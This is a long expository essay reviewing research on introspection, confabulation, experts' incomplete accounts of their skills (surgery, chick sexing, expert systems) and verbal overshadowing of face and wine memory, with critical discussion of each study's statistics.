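If people had no memory of their choice, questioning would not help them spot a swap. Petitmengin and colleagues tested this with 30 students. They handled two of each student's three swaps in the usual way. For the third, the student left the card face down and answered questions about the moment of choosing for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew that they had decided, but never why they had made the choice.

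Students eventually detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without them. They noticed 8 of the 25 and 5 of the 48 immediately. The 33% comes from a different laboratory but is close to the 36% that the Lund group had found when people could take as long as they liked.

Something about the interviews clearly helped the students notice the swap, because the interviews took so long that forgetting should have made them worse at it. But the comparison changed more than the style of questioning. In the ordinary trials, people explained their choice while looking at the wrong face, whereas the interviewed students rehearsed their memory of the right face before they saw the wrong one. The interviewer also knew about the swap, although the researchers say they checked that no question hinted at what the chosen face looked like. And anyone who has just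 spent half an hour discussing a photograph will probably examine it carefully when they see it.

The researchers conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable, but this goes beyond the evidence. A student who caught the swap remembered the face, but could still be wrong about why they liked it, just as the stocking shoppers knew which pair they had picked but were wrong about why. The researchers point out that some of the descriptions could be checked. If a student says that they looked at the left-hand picture first, a recording of their eye movements would show whether they did.

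Rebouillat and colleagues tried to measure such a surviving trace. Thirty people watched a face and a spiral superimposed on each other and freely chose which to attend to. One image faded in as the other faded out, so a computer could guess from electrical activity at the scalp which one the person was attending to. The computer then displayed its guess, or the opposite on a quarter of trials, and people reported which image they had been attending to and how sure they were. They knew the display was sometimes deceptive.

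Reports matched the computer's guess 71% of the time after honest feedback and 57% after deceptive feedback. They also matched it more often when the brain signal had strongly favored one image. So people seem to combine introspection with the feedback they have just received, and to rely more on the feedback when introspection gives them only weak evidence.

The computer made mistakes, so the 57% doesn't mean that deceptive feedback fooled people on the other 43% of trials. In training, when the researchers knew the answer, the computer was right only 78% of the time. If it was equally accurate in the main experiment, and its mistakes were unrelated to people's reports, then people were wrong about 32% of the time when the display was false and 18% when it was true. The feedback still affected people's reports, since the researchers chose the deceptive trials at random.

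The same problem casts some doubt on the paper's claim that people were more confident when they were confabulating. Suppose someone attends to the face, the computer wrongly guesses the spiral, and the "deceptive" feedback therefore shows the face. The person will confidently and correctly say that it was the face, and the analysis will count this as a confident confabulation. The problem remains even though the researchers found no sign that the strength of the brain signal differed between the computer's right and wrong guesses.

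Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the reverse illusion, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through an incorrect action. People apparently judge what they chose partly by what they remember doing.

### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

A famous false explanation in neuroscience came from P.S., a teenager whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. After this operation, a picture flashed to one side of where the patient is looking reaches only the opposite half of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech.

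Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of the split-brain patient P.S. and a snowy scene to his right. Asked to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, but he gave the explanation about the shed as fact rather than as a guess.

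Gazzaniga later proposed that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes up explanations for whatever the person does or feels. His proposal closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report plausible causes, but it also locates the process in the brain.

This vivid observation can't support much of that by itself. Researchers have studied only a few split-brain patients in depth, and most had lived with severe epilepsy for years, which may have changed how their brains were organized. P.S. was unusual even among them because his right hemisphere understood a good deal of language. More importantly, the surgery had cut the speaking half of his brain off from the real reason. His answer shows that a person can fill such a gap fluently and without noticing it, but people with intact brains may not have that gap.

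Brain damage does not always lead people to invent reasons for their actions. Moore and Haggard mention a patient with frontal lobe damage who picked up an apple during testing, peeled it and ate it. When asked why, he said that it was there. They cite this as an example of rationalizing after the event, but people with his condition tend to use whatever objects are in front of them, so his answer may have been accurate.

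### Which part of the report is false

Someone who says "I chose her because she has dark hair" makes three claims: that they chose this woman, that she has dark hair, and that her hair caused the choice. Different claims are false in different cases.

| Case | The choice | The reason | The link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings ("it was sheerer") | True | False | Possibly true, if the pair looked sheerer |
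| Swapped face ("she has dark hair") | False | True of the face in hand | False |
| P.S. and the shovel ("to clean the shed") | True | True, since shovels do clean sheds | False |
| Face that nobody swapped | True | Usually true | Unknown |

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that, for at least some of the swaps, the choice people report should not be classed as false, because they may really change their minds when they see what they supposedly chose. If so, they are right about what they now prefer and only fail to notice that it has changed. Consistent with this, people who later chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. They may have come to prefer it, or they may merely have believed they had chosen it before and wanted to be consistent.

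Even if they are right, this supports only the claim about the present. "I prefer her" may be true, but "I chose her because she has dark hair" is false, because the participant chose someone else before the swap. Similarly, an employer who has picked up the wrong file may sincerely come to favor the applicant in it and still give a false account of yesterday's decision.

The last row matters most for ordinary life, where people usually know what they chose. A swap can't show whether the link is true there, because it makes the explanation false by changing the choice. To test the link, a researcher would have to change the hair instead of the choice.

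## What experts leave out when they explain a skill

Experts who explain a skill often leave things out, which is a different problem from the false explanations people give for a swapped photograph. Everything an expert says may be true, and a student who followed it would still get stuck. To measure how much experts leave out, a researcher needs a full list of what the skill involves. Surgery suits this well because an operation is a series of steps that surgeons regularly explain to trainees.

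### How much surgeons omit

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, went through a long structured interview. The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The fuller account used for comparison came from the one interviewed surgeon and was approved by an eleventh. Writers on surgical training sometimes say that experts omit about 70% of what a novice needs to know, a claim that comes from this work by Clark, an education researcher, and his colleagues, but their figure covers only decisions.

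An earlier study gives more detail. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons, all of them admired teachers, as each showed a junior doctor how to do a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera). They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed the same three surgeons and used the interviews to write a list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, such as how hard it is safe to push. (The paper gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16, and the percentages fit 16 better.)

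The surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps while teaching. But telling a trainee to pass the camera around the bend near the spleen doesn't explain how to get it there. When the researchers counted only the steps that a surgeon had explained how to do, the figures fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. For decisions, the figures were 43%, 25% and 38%.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons again taught on film, but this time the researchers also interviewed three others to help produce the list. It had 46 items: 27 actions, 5 decisions and 14 points of clinical knowledge. The teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge. Their other omissions look much like those of the colonoscopy surgeons (each figure is an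 average over three teachers):

| Procedure | Actions not mentioned | Actions with no account of how | Decisions not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 48% | 65% | 65% |
| Cricothyrotomy | 51% | 87% | 73% |

Surgeons omit decisions more than actions only if naming an action counts as describing it. If they must also explain how to perform the action, they do no better on actions than on decisions, and in the cricothyrotomy study they did worse on actions.

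These rates probably overstate how much the surgeons were unable to say. The colonoscopy list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might well not bother to mention during the procedure. A list that combines several surgeons' accounts may also contain steps that one of them never uses. But the surgeons weren't just sparing their trainees the details. When an interviewer asked the cricothyrotomy teachers to describe the whole operation, with no trainee to overload, they gave only 20 of the 46 items on average, hardly more than while teaching.

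### Asking about one decision at a time

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interviewing methods for recovering the parts of a skill that an observer can't see. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe interviewing six trauma surgeons this way, again about cricothyrotomy. The interviewer asked each surgeon what the operation was for, when to do it and when not to, what equipment it needed, and what the steps were. For each decision, the interviewer also asked what the alternatives were and what would make the surgeon choose one over another. Each surgeon corrected a written version of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six versions into one document and sent it to all six for further correction.

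Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that this work takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two surgical societies, allows three to six months and typically calls for more than 15 experts. It also has interviewers ask about errors the experts have made or seen.

In the cricothyrotomy study, prompting surgeons with questions raised the average number of items they mentioned from 20 to 31. The third still missing could be knowledge they couldn't put into words even when prompted, or steps they don't take.

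Sullivan and colleagues say experts leave things out because years of practice have made the skill automatic, so that they have lost access to what they do. That seems too strong, because the items missing from the colonoscopy lessons were on the list only because the same three surgeons had supplied them in interviews. The surgeons are more like someone who can't list every street between home and work but knows at each corner which way to turn.

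When an interviewer presses a surgeon for the exact conditions under which she would choose one action over another, she may work out what a sensible surgeon would do and report that, rather than what she does herself. Nisbett and Wilson thought people generally do this when someone asks for their reasons. Other surgeons' approval can't rule it out, because it shows that a rule is plausible, not that anyone follows it. The omission studies compared what surgeons said with a list made from other things surgeons said, so they are good evidence that the first account was incomplete but much weaker evidence that the fuller one was true.

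If the recovered steps are useful, trainees who learn them should do better. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to the usual cricothyrotomy course or to one based on the six interviews. Surgeons who didn't know which course each trainee had taken then watched the trainees operate on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.14. But the researchers had written the new course from the same checklist they used for scoring, so to some extent it taught to the test. The two groups also had different instructors. Their scores on a separate knowledge test didn't differ significantly.

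Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, combined this trial with three others and found an advantage in technical performance of about two standard deviations. If that is right, the average trainee from the new courses would outperform roughly 98% of those from the ordinary ones. Such a large effect is hard to believe of any change to a syllabus, and the four trials had only 41 trainees in the new courses and 47 in the ordinary ones. Two further trials, with medical students only, found no benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that beginners need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of detail.

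Such courses probably help trainee surgeons, though likely by less than two standard deviations. Even a large benefit would show only that the recovered steps are good advice, not that experts follow them, because beginners might do best with rules that no expert still uses.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch, so they don't pay to feed birds that will never lay. The sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for the bead, a swelling about the size of a pinhead. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second.

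Philosophers and psychologists often cite chicken sexing as a skill that nobody can explain. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference between the nine males and nine females in a published set of chick pictures. He then came across a newspaper profile of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe watching Carlson work and asking him to circle the critical area in each picture. In the circled areas, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed that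 this was the difference.

Carlson had told the researchers where to look, and they had worked out which shapes to look for there. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the profession was somewhat better at describing its skill than its reputation suggested. The researchers put the location and the shapes on a single page of instructions. They told readers to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture, look between or just above their ends, and judge whether the swelling there was round like a ball or watermelon, or flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

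They tested the page on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. Before any instruction, these novices classified about 60% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Half of them then read the page for about a minute and classified 84% correctly when shown the same pictures in a new order. Novices who tried again without the page fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, got 72%.

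This doesn't mean that a minute's reading makes anyone better than a professional. The pictures came from articles written to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting them by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%, but the professionals reported a best accuracy of about 99% at work. There they can press on a live chick's bead and watch its shape change. They also have to handle the bird, a skill the novices didn't learn from the page. The professionals estimated that it had taken them two or three months to reach 95%, and years more to learn the rare types. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything.

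The errors are more informative than the scores. Before instruction, the pictures that novices found hard correlated only weakly with the ones that professionals found hard (0.21), but afterwards the correlation was 0.82. All five professionals misclassified one female whose concave bead looks convex from the angle of the photograph, a mistake to be expected from someone relying on shape. The studies of surgeons report no comparable evidence. A rule that reproduces an expert's mistakes as well as their successes is probably close to what the expert is doing, at least with photographs. The rule is unlikely to capture everything the sexers do, since they also said that they matched chicks against remembered types. Biederman and Shiffrar thought this was how they handled birds whose bead has no clear shape.

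Horsey argues that the skill isn't unusual. Most people can't say how they recognize a chair or a tiger either, and what feels like recognizing the whole thing at once usually depends on particular features. He describes some birdwatchers who didn't recognize the overall look of a distant wading bird. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The birdwatchers had evidently been relying on the tail to recognize the species, whether or not any of them would have mentioned it.

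When an expert says they can't explain a skill, it may be that nobody has asked in the right way. Answering "How do you know?" requires a theory of one's own judgment, while answering "Where do you look?" only requires pointing. Carlson could answer the second question easily, and that was enough because there was a simple feature in the place he pointed to. When Britain needed people to identify aircraft in 1940, it had enthusiasts who could do it expertly but had no idea how to teach it, and instructors had to develop their courses partly by trial and error.

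### Getting rules out of experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems had to ask specialists how they did their work. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem, usually through rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this disease". A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote the answers down as rules, ran the program, and went back to ask about its mistakes. The computer could apply the rules quickly, but getting them out of the specialist was slow, and engineers came to call this stage the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Kochevar and Johnson write in *Problem Solving is What You Do When You Don't Know* that people who develop expert skill "typically lose the ability to tell us what they do".

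Even a successful interview could leave a lot out. The medical program MYCIN had rules for interpreting laboratory cultures from patients who might have a blood infection or meningitis, but none for when a doctor should suspect an infection and order the culture. The family doctor's hunch about the boy with the cough relied on that kind of knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out that the rules in such systems also often didn't specify where the knowledge in them stopped applying.

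The rules could also be sound without describing how a doctor thinks. This became a practical problem when researchers tried to use MYCIN to teach students. *NEOMYCIN*, an account of that work, explains that MYCIN used the same data as a physician and some of the same concepts, but searched exhaustively through the possibilities, which people don't do. The researchers concluded that they had to reorganize the rules and add a model of how people reach a diagnosis.

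Experts could also give a textbook rule that they didn't follow. For example, an engineer who interviewed the Plymouth doctors would have written a rule favoring cholesterol-lowering drugs for patients with a family history of heart disease, even though most of the doctors' ratings showed no detectable sign of that rule.

More careful interviewing helps with omissions, because a missing step leaves a gap that the next question can fill. It helps much less when the doctor states a rule that sounds right but doesn't match how the doctor actually decides, because the engineer has no reason to keep asking. To catch that error, the engineer would have to run the rules on patients the doctor had already judged and check whether the rules reproduced those judgments, including the wrong ones.

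## Describing a face and then failing to recognize it

Describing a thing might make people worse at recognizing it. Interviewers who press an expert for more detail usually overlook this risk and assume the worst they can get is a useless or false answer. Much of the evidence for the effect comes from research on eyewitnesses. Police routinely ask a witness to describe the criminal and may later show the witness a lineup, a set of people or photographs that includes the suspect. If describing the criminal makes a witness worse at recognizing him, the police are damaging their own evidence by asking.

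### The robbery video

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler named verbal overshadowing in 1990, in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues later repeated the main experiment and described it in *Registered replication report* (2014). People watched a video, less than a minute long, of a staged bank robbery, and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Next, half of them described the robber in writing, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then saw eight photographs, one of which showed the robber, and could either pick a face or say that he wasn't there.

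Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes report in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* that 64% of the people who had listed capitals picked the robber, compared with only 39% of those who had described him. In another of the 1990 experiments, people wrote the description straight after the video and then did an unrelated task. Here too, describing the robber seemed to do a lot of harm, with 49% of describers picking him against 71% of the others. But the experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for that 22-point difference ran from less than 1 point to 44.

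Schooler and Engstler-Schooler also found that describing a color made people worse at recognizing it. Putting a brief spoken statement into words didn't harm memory for it, and may have slightly improved it. This suggested that describing something harms memory for it when it is hard to put into words, like a face or a shade of blue.

Another experiment tested whether describing a face destroys the memory of it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) explain the reasoning in *Attenuating Verbal Overshadowing Through Color Retrieval Cues*. If people consult an accurate visual memory first and a less accurate verbal one second, hurrying them should leave less time for the verbal memory to interfere. People who had described the face showed less impairment when they had to choose quickly, so the visual memory had apparently survived.

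Brandimonte and colleagues found something similar with line drawings. People memorized six drawings on colored cards, then tried to find two joined letters in each one by rotating it in their minds. They did worse with drawings that were easy to name, presumably because they had remembered the name at the expense of the exact shape. Seeing the color of the card again just before the task reduced this disadvantage.

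### Doubts about the size of the effect

Other laboratories had trouble getting results as large as those from 1990. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, combined 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people and found a small average effect of 0.12. Alogna and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that people who described the face were about 12 percentage points less likely to pick the right person, half the original difference. Meissner and Brigham also found that the effect was more likely when the lineup came immediately after the description, and when the instructions pushed people to describe the face in detail.

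Even 12 points could have been too high. Small studies often miss a real effect by chance, so a group of them should include many failures. Gregory Francis calculated in 2012 that the published studies of verbal overshadowing had found the effect more often than their size made likely. The probable reason is that researchers had left some failures unpublished. Meissner and Brigham had looked for missing studies and found no substantial sign of any, but Alogna and colleagues think this earlier method was less sensitive than Francis's.

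### The 2014 replication

To settle the matter, the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* recruited 31 laboratories in 2013 to repeat the experiment with the original video and photographs. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data and had to test at least 50 people in each of the two conditions, for a combined minimum of 3,100.

The shared instructions mistakenly told people to describe the robber straight after the video, before the 20-minute task (now a crossword) instead of after it, as in the experiment the laboratories meant to repeat. Schooler had checked the instructions and missed the mistake. One laboratory eventually noticed it, and 22 laboratories then ran a second version in the intended order, with at least 30 people per condition. The organizers decided on this before anyone had analyzed the first results, so disappointment with those results can't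 have been the reason.

The percentages below are of people who correctly picked the robber.

| When people described the robber | 1990: others / describers | 2014: others / describers | Difference in 2014 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | 71% / 49% | 55% / 51% | 4 points (1 to 7) |
| 20 minutes later, just before the lineup | 64% / 39% | 54% / 38% | 16 points (12 to 20) |

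In all 22 laboratories where participants described the robber after a delay, describers did worse than non-describers. In the 31 laboratories where participants described the robber at once, describers did better in ten, and no single laboratory's results ruled out an effect of zero. The combined data from these 31 laboratories do show a small effect, which a count of statistically significant results would have missed.

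Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, wrote that he had agreed to help with the replication because he expected either result to support one of his ideas. Success would support verbal overshadowing, while failure would support the "decline effect", his idea that reported effects tend to shrink as scientists repeat the studies. Afterwards he claimed some support for both. He thought the replication had shown beyond doubt that verbal overshadowing exists, but noted that the effects were smaller than in 1990 and depended more on timing.

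Schooler offered two ordinary explanations for the shrinkage. The early studies were small, so their strong results may have been due to luck, and later researchers may have changed details without realizing that they mattered. He also sensed that "something else may be going on", because he had repeatedly seen strong results in his first studies of a new subject and weaker ones later. Luck could explain that pattern too. Researchers tend to continue with ideas that work the first time, and some of those will have worked partly by chance, so they should expect many of their favorite effects to weaken.

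### What describing might do to a witness

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler thought the description itself impaired recognition. A witness who has written that the robber had dark hair and a round face may later look for someone who fits those words, even though many people do. If they were right, people who give worse descriptions should do worse at the lineup, and describing a face should impair memory only for that face.

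Some evidence supports this. In an experiment that Chin and Schooler review, the effect was strongest when people had to fill 25 lines with description, even if they felt they were guessing. In another, people who went through an elaborate interview gave more incorrect details, and those who made more of these errors did worse at the lineup. But many studies have found no such link, and the harm can spread beyond the described face. In one experiment, describing the last of 13 faces made people worse at recognizing the other 12 as well.

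Another account is that describing a face changes how people look at faces. People mostly recognize a face as a whole, but they have to describe it one feature at a time. If they are still thinking about separate noses and eyebrows when the lineup appears, they should do badly with any face, even one they haven't described. The effect should also wear off once something else occupies them, and Chin and Schooler report that listening to music or working on a maze before the lineup removed it.

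This account also predicts that face recognition could get worse even when people don't describe anything. Macrae and Lewis (2002), in *Do I Know You?*, tested this with the robbery video and large letters made up of small ones, such as a big S made of little Js. Compared with people who had been reading, those who had been naming the small letters were worse at picking out the robber, and those who had been naming the large letters were better. This is good evidence that attention to details can disrupt face recognition, but it doesn't show that describing a face draws attention to details in the same way. Chin and Schooler acknowledged in 2008 that surprisingly little research had measured this directly.

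In the remaining account, which Clare and Lewandowsky suggested in 2004, trying to describe a face makes people realize how hard the task is, so they become reluctant to pick anyone. This account doesn't involve any damage to memory or recognition. The robber was always in the lineup in the 1990 experiment, so a witness who picked no one was always wrong. If reluctance is the whole explanation, describers should do no worse than other witnesses when they have to pick someone, and better when the robber isn't there, and Clare and Lewandowsky found both.

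People's mistakes in the 2014 replication also fit this account. Among people who got the answer wrong, describers were less likely than the others to have picked an innocent person, by 12 percentage points in the first version and 15 in the second, and more likely to have said that the robber wasn't there. But caution probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Schooler pointed out that the 1990 experiment with limited time had found an effect even though people couldn't answer "not present", and at least two later studies found one under the same condition.

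### Why fewer correct picks need not mean worse memory

Researchers could easily mistake caution for forgetting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 witnesses have not described the robber. Half see a lineup that includes him, and half see one in which an innocent suspect replaces him.

Of the 100 witnesses who see the robber, 40 find him a strong match to their memory and 20 a moderate one. Of the 100 who see the innocent suspect, 5 find him a strong match and 15 a moderate one. If witnesses pick anyone who is at least a moderate match, they will make 60 correct picks and 20 false ones.

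Now suppose another 200 witnesses have equally good memories, but describing the robber has made them cautious, so they pick only a strong match. They make 40 correct picks and 5 false ones. A last group of 200 is as willing to pick as the witnesses who described nothing, but describing the robber has blurred their memory of him.

| Invented group | Picks of the robber, out of 100 | Picks of the innocent suspect, out of 100 | Share of these picks that are right |
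|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Described him, same memory, more cautious | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Described him, worse memory, equally willing | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The last column is

share right = correct picks ÷ (correct picks + false picks)

and assumes that the robber is in half of the lineups. A researcher who only used lineups with the robber in them would see a fall from 60 to 40 in both groups of describers, and couldn't tell whose memory had suffered. But a jury would want to trust the cautious describers more than the witnesses who described nothing, and trust the ones with blurred memories less.

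Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, made this objection to the 2014 replication, which, like the original, always included the robber. They argued that psychologists shouldn't advise courts about witnesses who have given descriptions until someone had also run the experiment with innocent suspects.

Researchers can separate memory from caution by comparing groups at the same level of caution. In the example, if the witnesses who gave no description had also picked only strong matches, they would have made 40 correct picks and 5 false ones, the same as the cautious describers. Real witnesses can't report the strength of their memory that precisely, but they can say how confident they are. Researchers therefore count only the most confident picks, then add the next most confident, and so on, plotting correct picks against false ones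 at each stage to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A higher curve means better discrimination, which is the ability to tell guilty people from innocent ones, regardless of how willing a witness is to choose.

### Caution and worse discrimination

Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes ran the missing experiments online, with 3,880 people and the original video. In two of the four, people saw a lineup of six. In the other two, they saw a single photograph and had to say whether it showed the robber, which police call a showup. The percentage for describers always comes first.

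| Experiment | Picked the robber | Picked an innocent suspect | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup, description straight after the video | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | No clear difference |
| Lineup, description 20 minutes later | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | Worse for describers |
| Single photograph, description straight after the video | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | No clear difference |
| Single photograph, description 20 minutes later | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | Worse for describers |

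(None of the innocent people in the lineups was a designated suspect, so the researchers divided the number of false picks by six to estimate how often any one of them would be chosen.)

Describers were more cautious in all four experiments. Caution was the only clear difference when they described the robber straight away, but when they described him after a delay, they were also worse at telling him from other people. For the single photographs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70 for describers and 0.77 for the others, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and never being wrong gives 1. Clare and Lewandowsky were therefore right that describing makes people cautious, but caution can't explain all of the large effect in the second version of the replication.

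Even so, the describers' picks were about as trustworthy as anyone else's. By the formula above, about 84% of describers' suspect picks were right in the delayed lineup experiment, compared with 87% for the others. Describers remembered the face less well but chose more cautiously, and the effects on reliability roughly canceled out. Confidence was much more informative. In that experiment, highly confident picks of a suspect were right 91% of the time for people who had described the robber and 95% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. A juror would learn more from how sure the witness was at the lineup than from whether they had described the suspect first.

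Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, also found that people who had freely described a criminal discriminated worse than people who hadn't described him. Making people report everything they could made them more cautious but didn't reduce discrimination further. People told to report only accurate information discriminated better than either of these groups. This suggests that the wording of the request matters, and that some of the harm comes from details people aren't sure about.

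### Which delay matters

Wilson and colleagues think delay does harm because it makes descriptions vaguer. Participants who described the robber after 20 minutes used fewer words that distinguished him from the other men, such as "chin" and "wavy". Someone who then relied on the description would look for features that most of the lineup shared.

To check this, the researchers gave 128 new people, who had not seen the video, one description each and asked them to pick the robber from eight photographs. They succeeded 14% of the time with an immediate description and 3% with a delayed one, or about nine people compared with two. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so even the immediate descriptions were almost useless. The experiment suggests that delayed descriptions are worse, but not that relying on them caused the witnesses' mistakes.

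Moving the description later in the 2014 replication lengthened the time between the video and the description, but it also removed the 20 minutes between the description and the lineup. Either change could have produced the larger effect. If describing a face impairs recognition by drawing attention to separate features, for instance, the effect would have been larger because people hadn't had time to recover before the lineup.

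The same difficulty affects the largest recent study, *Nonlinear effect amplification*, which Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues ran online in 2020 with 4,501 American adults. Describing the robber 5 or 10 minutes after the video made almost no difference, but describing him after 15 minutes lowered correct picks by about 7 percentage points, and after 20 minutes by about 6. In a second study of 3,174 people, the change came between 12 and 14 minutes, and the researchers suggest that memories may become especially vulnerable to being put into words at about that time.

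But the lineup came 25 minutes after the video for everyone, so people who described the robber after 5 minutes had 15 minutes to recover before the lineup, while people who described him after 20 minutes had none. The results could equally mean that the effect wears off within about ten minutes of describing a face.

It's also unclear how much of the loss came from worse memory. At 20 minutes, 39% of describers said the robber wasn't in the lineup, compared with 23% of the others. Among people who picked someone, both groups were right 39% of the time, so caution could explain the whole difference. At 15 minutes, however, describers who picked someone were right only 32% of the time, against 39% for the others. It would be odd if describing the robber harmed memory at 15 minutes but only made people more cautious at 20, and some of this is probably noise. Every lineup included the robber,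 so the study can't properly separate worse memory from greater caution.

The effect was also fragile in the researchers' pilot tests. It appeared among people using desktop computers but not tablets or phones, and it was weaker when people filled the delay with questionnaires instead of puzzles.

To find out which delay matters, researchers need to vary one and hold the other fixed. In *Verbal overshadowing at an immediate task-test delay is independent of video-task delay*, Marmurek, Rusyn and colleagues (2022) report that when people see the lineup straight after describing the face, the effect doesn't depend on how long they waited to describe it. That counts against the idea that late descriptions do harm because they are vague, and against the idea of a vulnerable period some minutes after the video. One study that finds no difference can't settle this, given how many people it took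 to measure the effect at all. But if the result holds up, police could safely ask for a description at any time, as long as they didn't show the witness a lineup straight afterward.

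## Putting taste, movement and insight into words

Nearly everyone recognizes faces well but describes them badly. Experiments with faces therefore can't easily show whether describing something impairs recognition in itself or only when people perceive it much better than they can describe it. Wine is more useful for testing this, because some people who drink a lot of it have learned to describe it and others haven't.

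### Drinkers with a palate and no vocabulary

In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested 107 adults. Thirty-nine drank red wine less than once a month. Another 43 drank it about seven times a month but had little or no formal training. The other 25 were experts who drank it about ten times a month, and most had worked in roles such as retailer, wine-maker or competition judge.

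Everyone spent up to a minute tasting a red wine from an opaque cup. For the next four minutes, half of them wrote a description precise enough for someone else to pick out the wine, and the other half did a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated each from 1 (certainly not the same wine) to 7 (certainly the same). Each person's score was

score = rating of the right wine − average rating of the other three

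so 6 was perfect and 0 meant that they couldn't tell the wines apart.

Describing the wine lowered the untrained drinkers' scores, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about once in 60 tries. It made almost no difference to the experts' scores. People who rarely drank red wine did somewhat better after describing it, though that could easily have been luck.

Melcher and Schooler had predicted that describing a wine would impair later recognition only in the untrained drinkers. They thought describing a wine makes people rely on what they can say about it instead of on what they tasted. That would do little harm to people with neither a palate nor a vocabulary, or to experts, whose words are about as good as their palates. But untrained drinkers would be relying on a poor description instead of a good memory. Among people who did the crossword, the untrained drinkers recognized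 the wine about as well as the experts did, yet they averaged only 1.9 out of 4 on a wine quiz, compared with 3.8 for the experts.

Another pattern in the scores fits this explanation. Among people who did the crossword, more frequent drinkers of red wine did better. Among those who described the wine, people with higher quiz scores did better, and drinking frequency made no difference once quiz scores were taken into account.

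The non-drinkers improved slightly, perhaps because they tended to pick one or two obvious features and repeat them for four minutes. One wrote at length about how bitter a wine was, comparing it to olive juice and castor oil. This is a crude description, but a useful one to remember if only one of the four wines is bitter.

The evidence that describing a wine harms untrained drinkers' memory of it is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't harm experts' memory. Only about a dozen experts described the wine, so the study could have missed a fair amount of harm. The harm to untrained drinkers also disappeared when everyone repeated the procedure with a second set of wines. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people may have learned to switch between their words and their memory of the taste. If so, describing wine may do little harm to people who do it regularly.

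People also choose whether to study wine, and those who do may differ in other ways, so a better test would provide the training. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, describe a later experiment in which Melcher and Schooler taught some people to recognize types of mushrooms by sight and taught others concepts about them. After training, describing a mushroom harmed recognition only among those who had trained by sight, as the wine results would predict.

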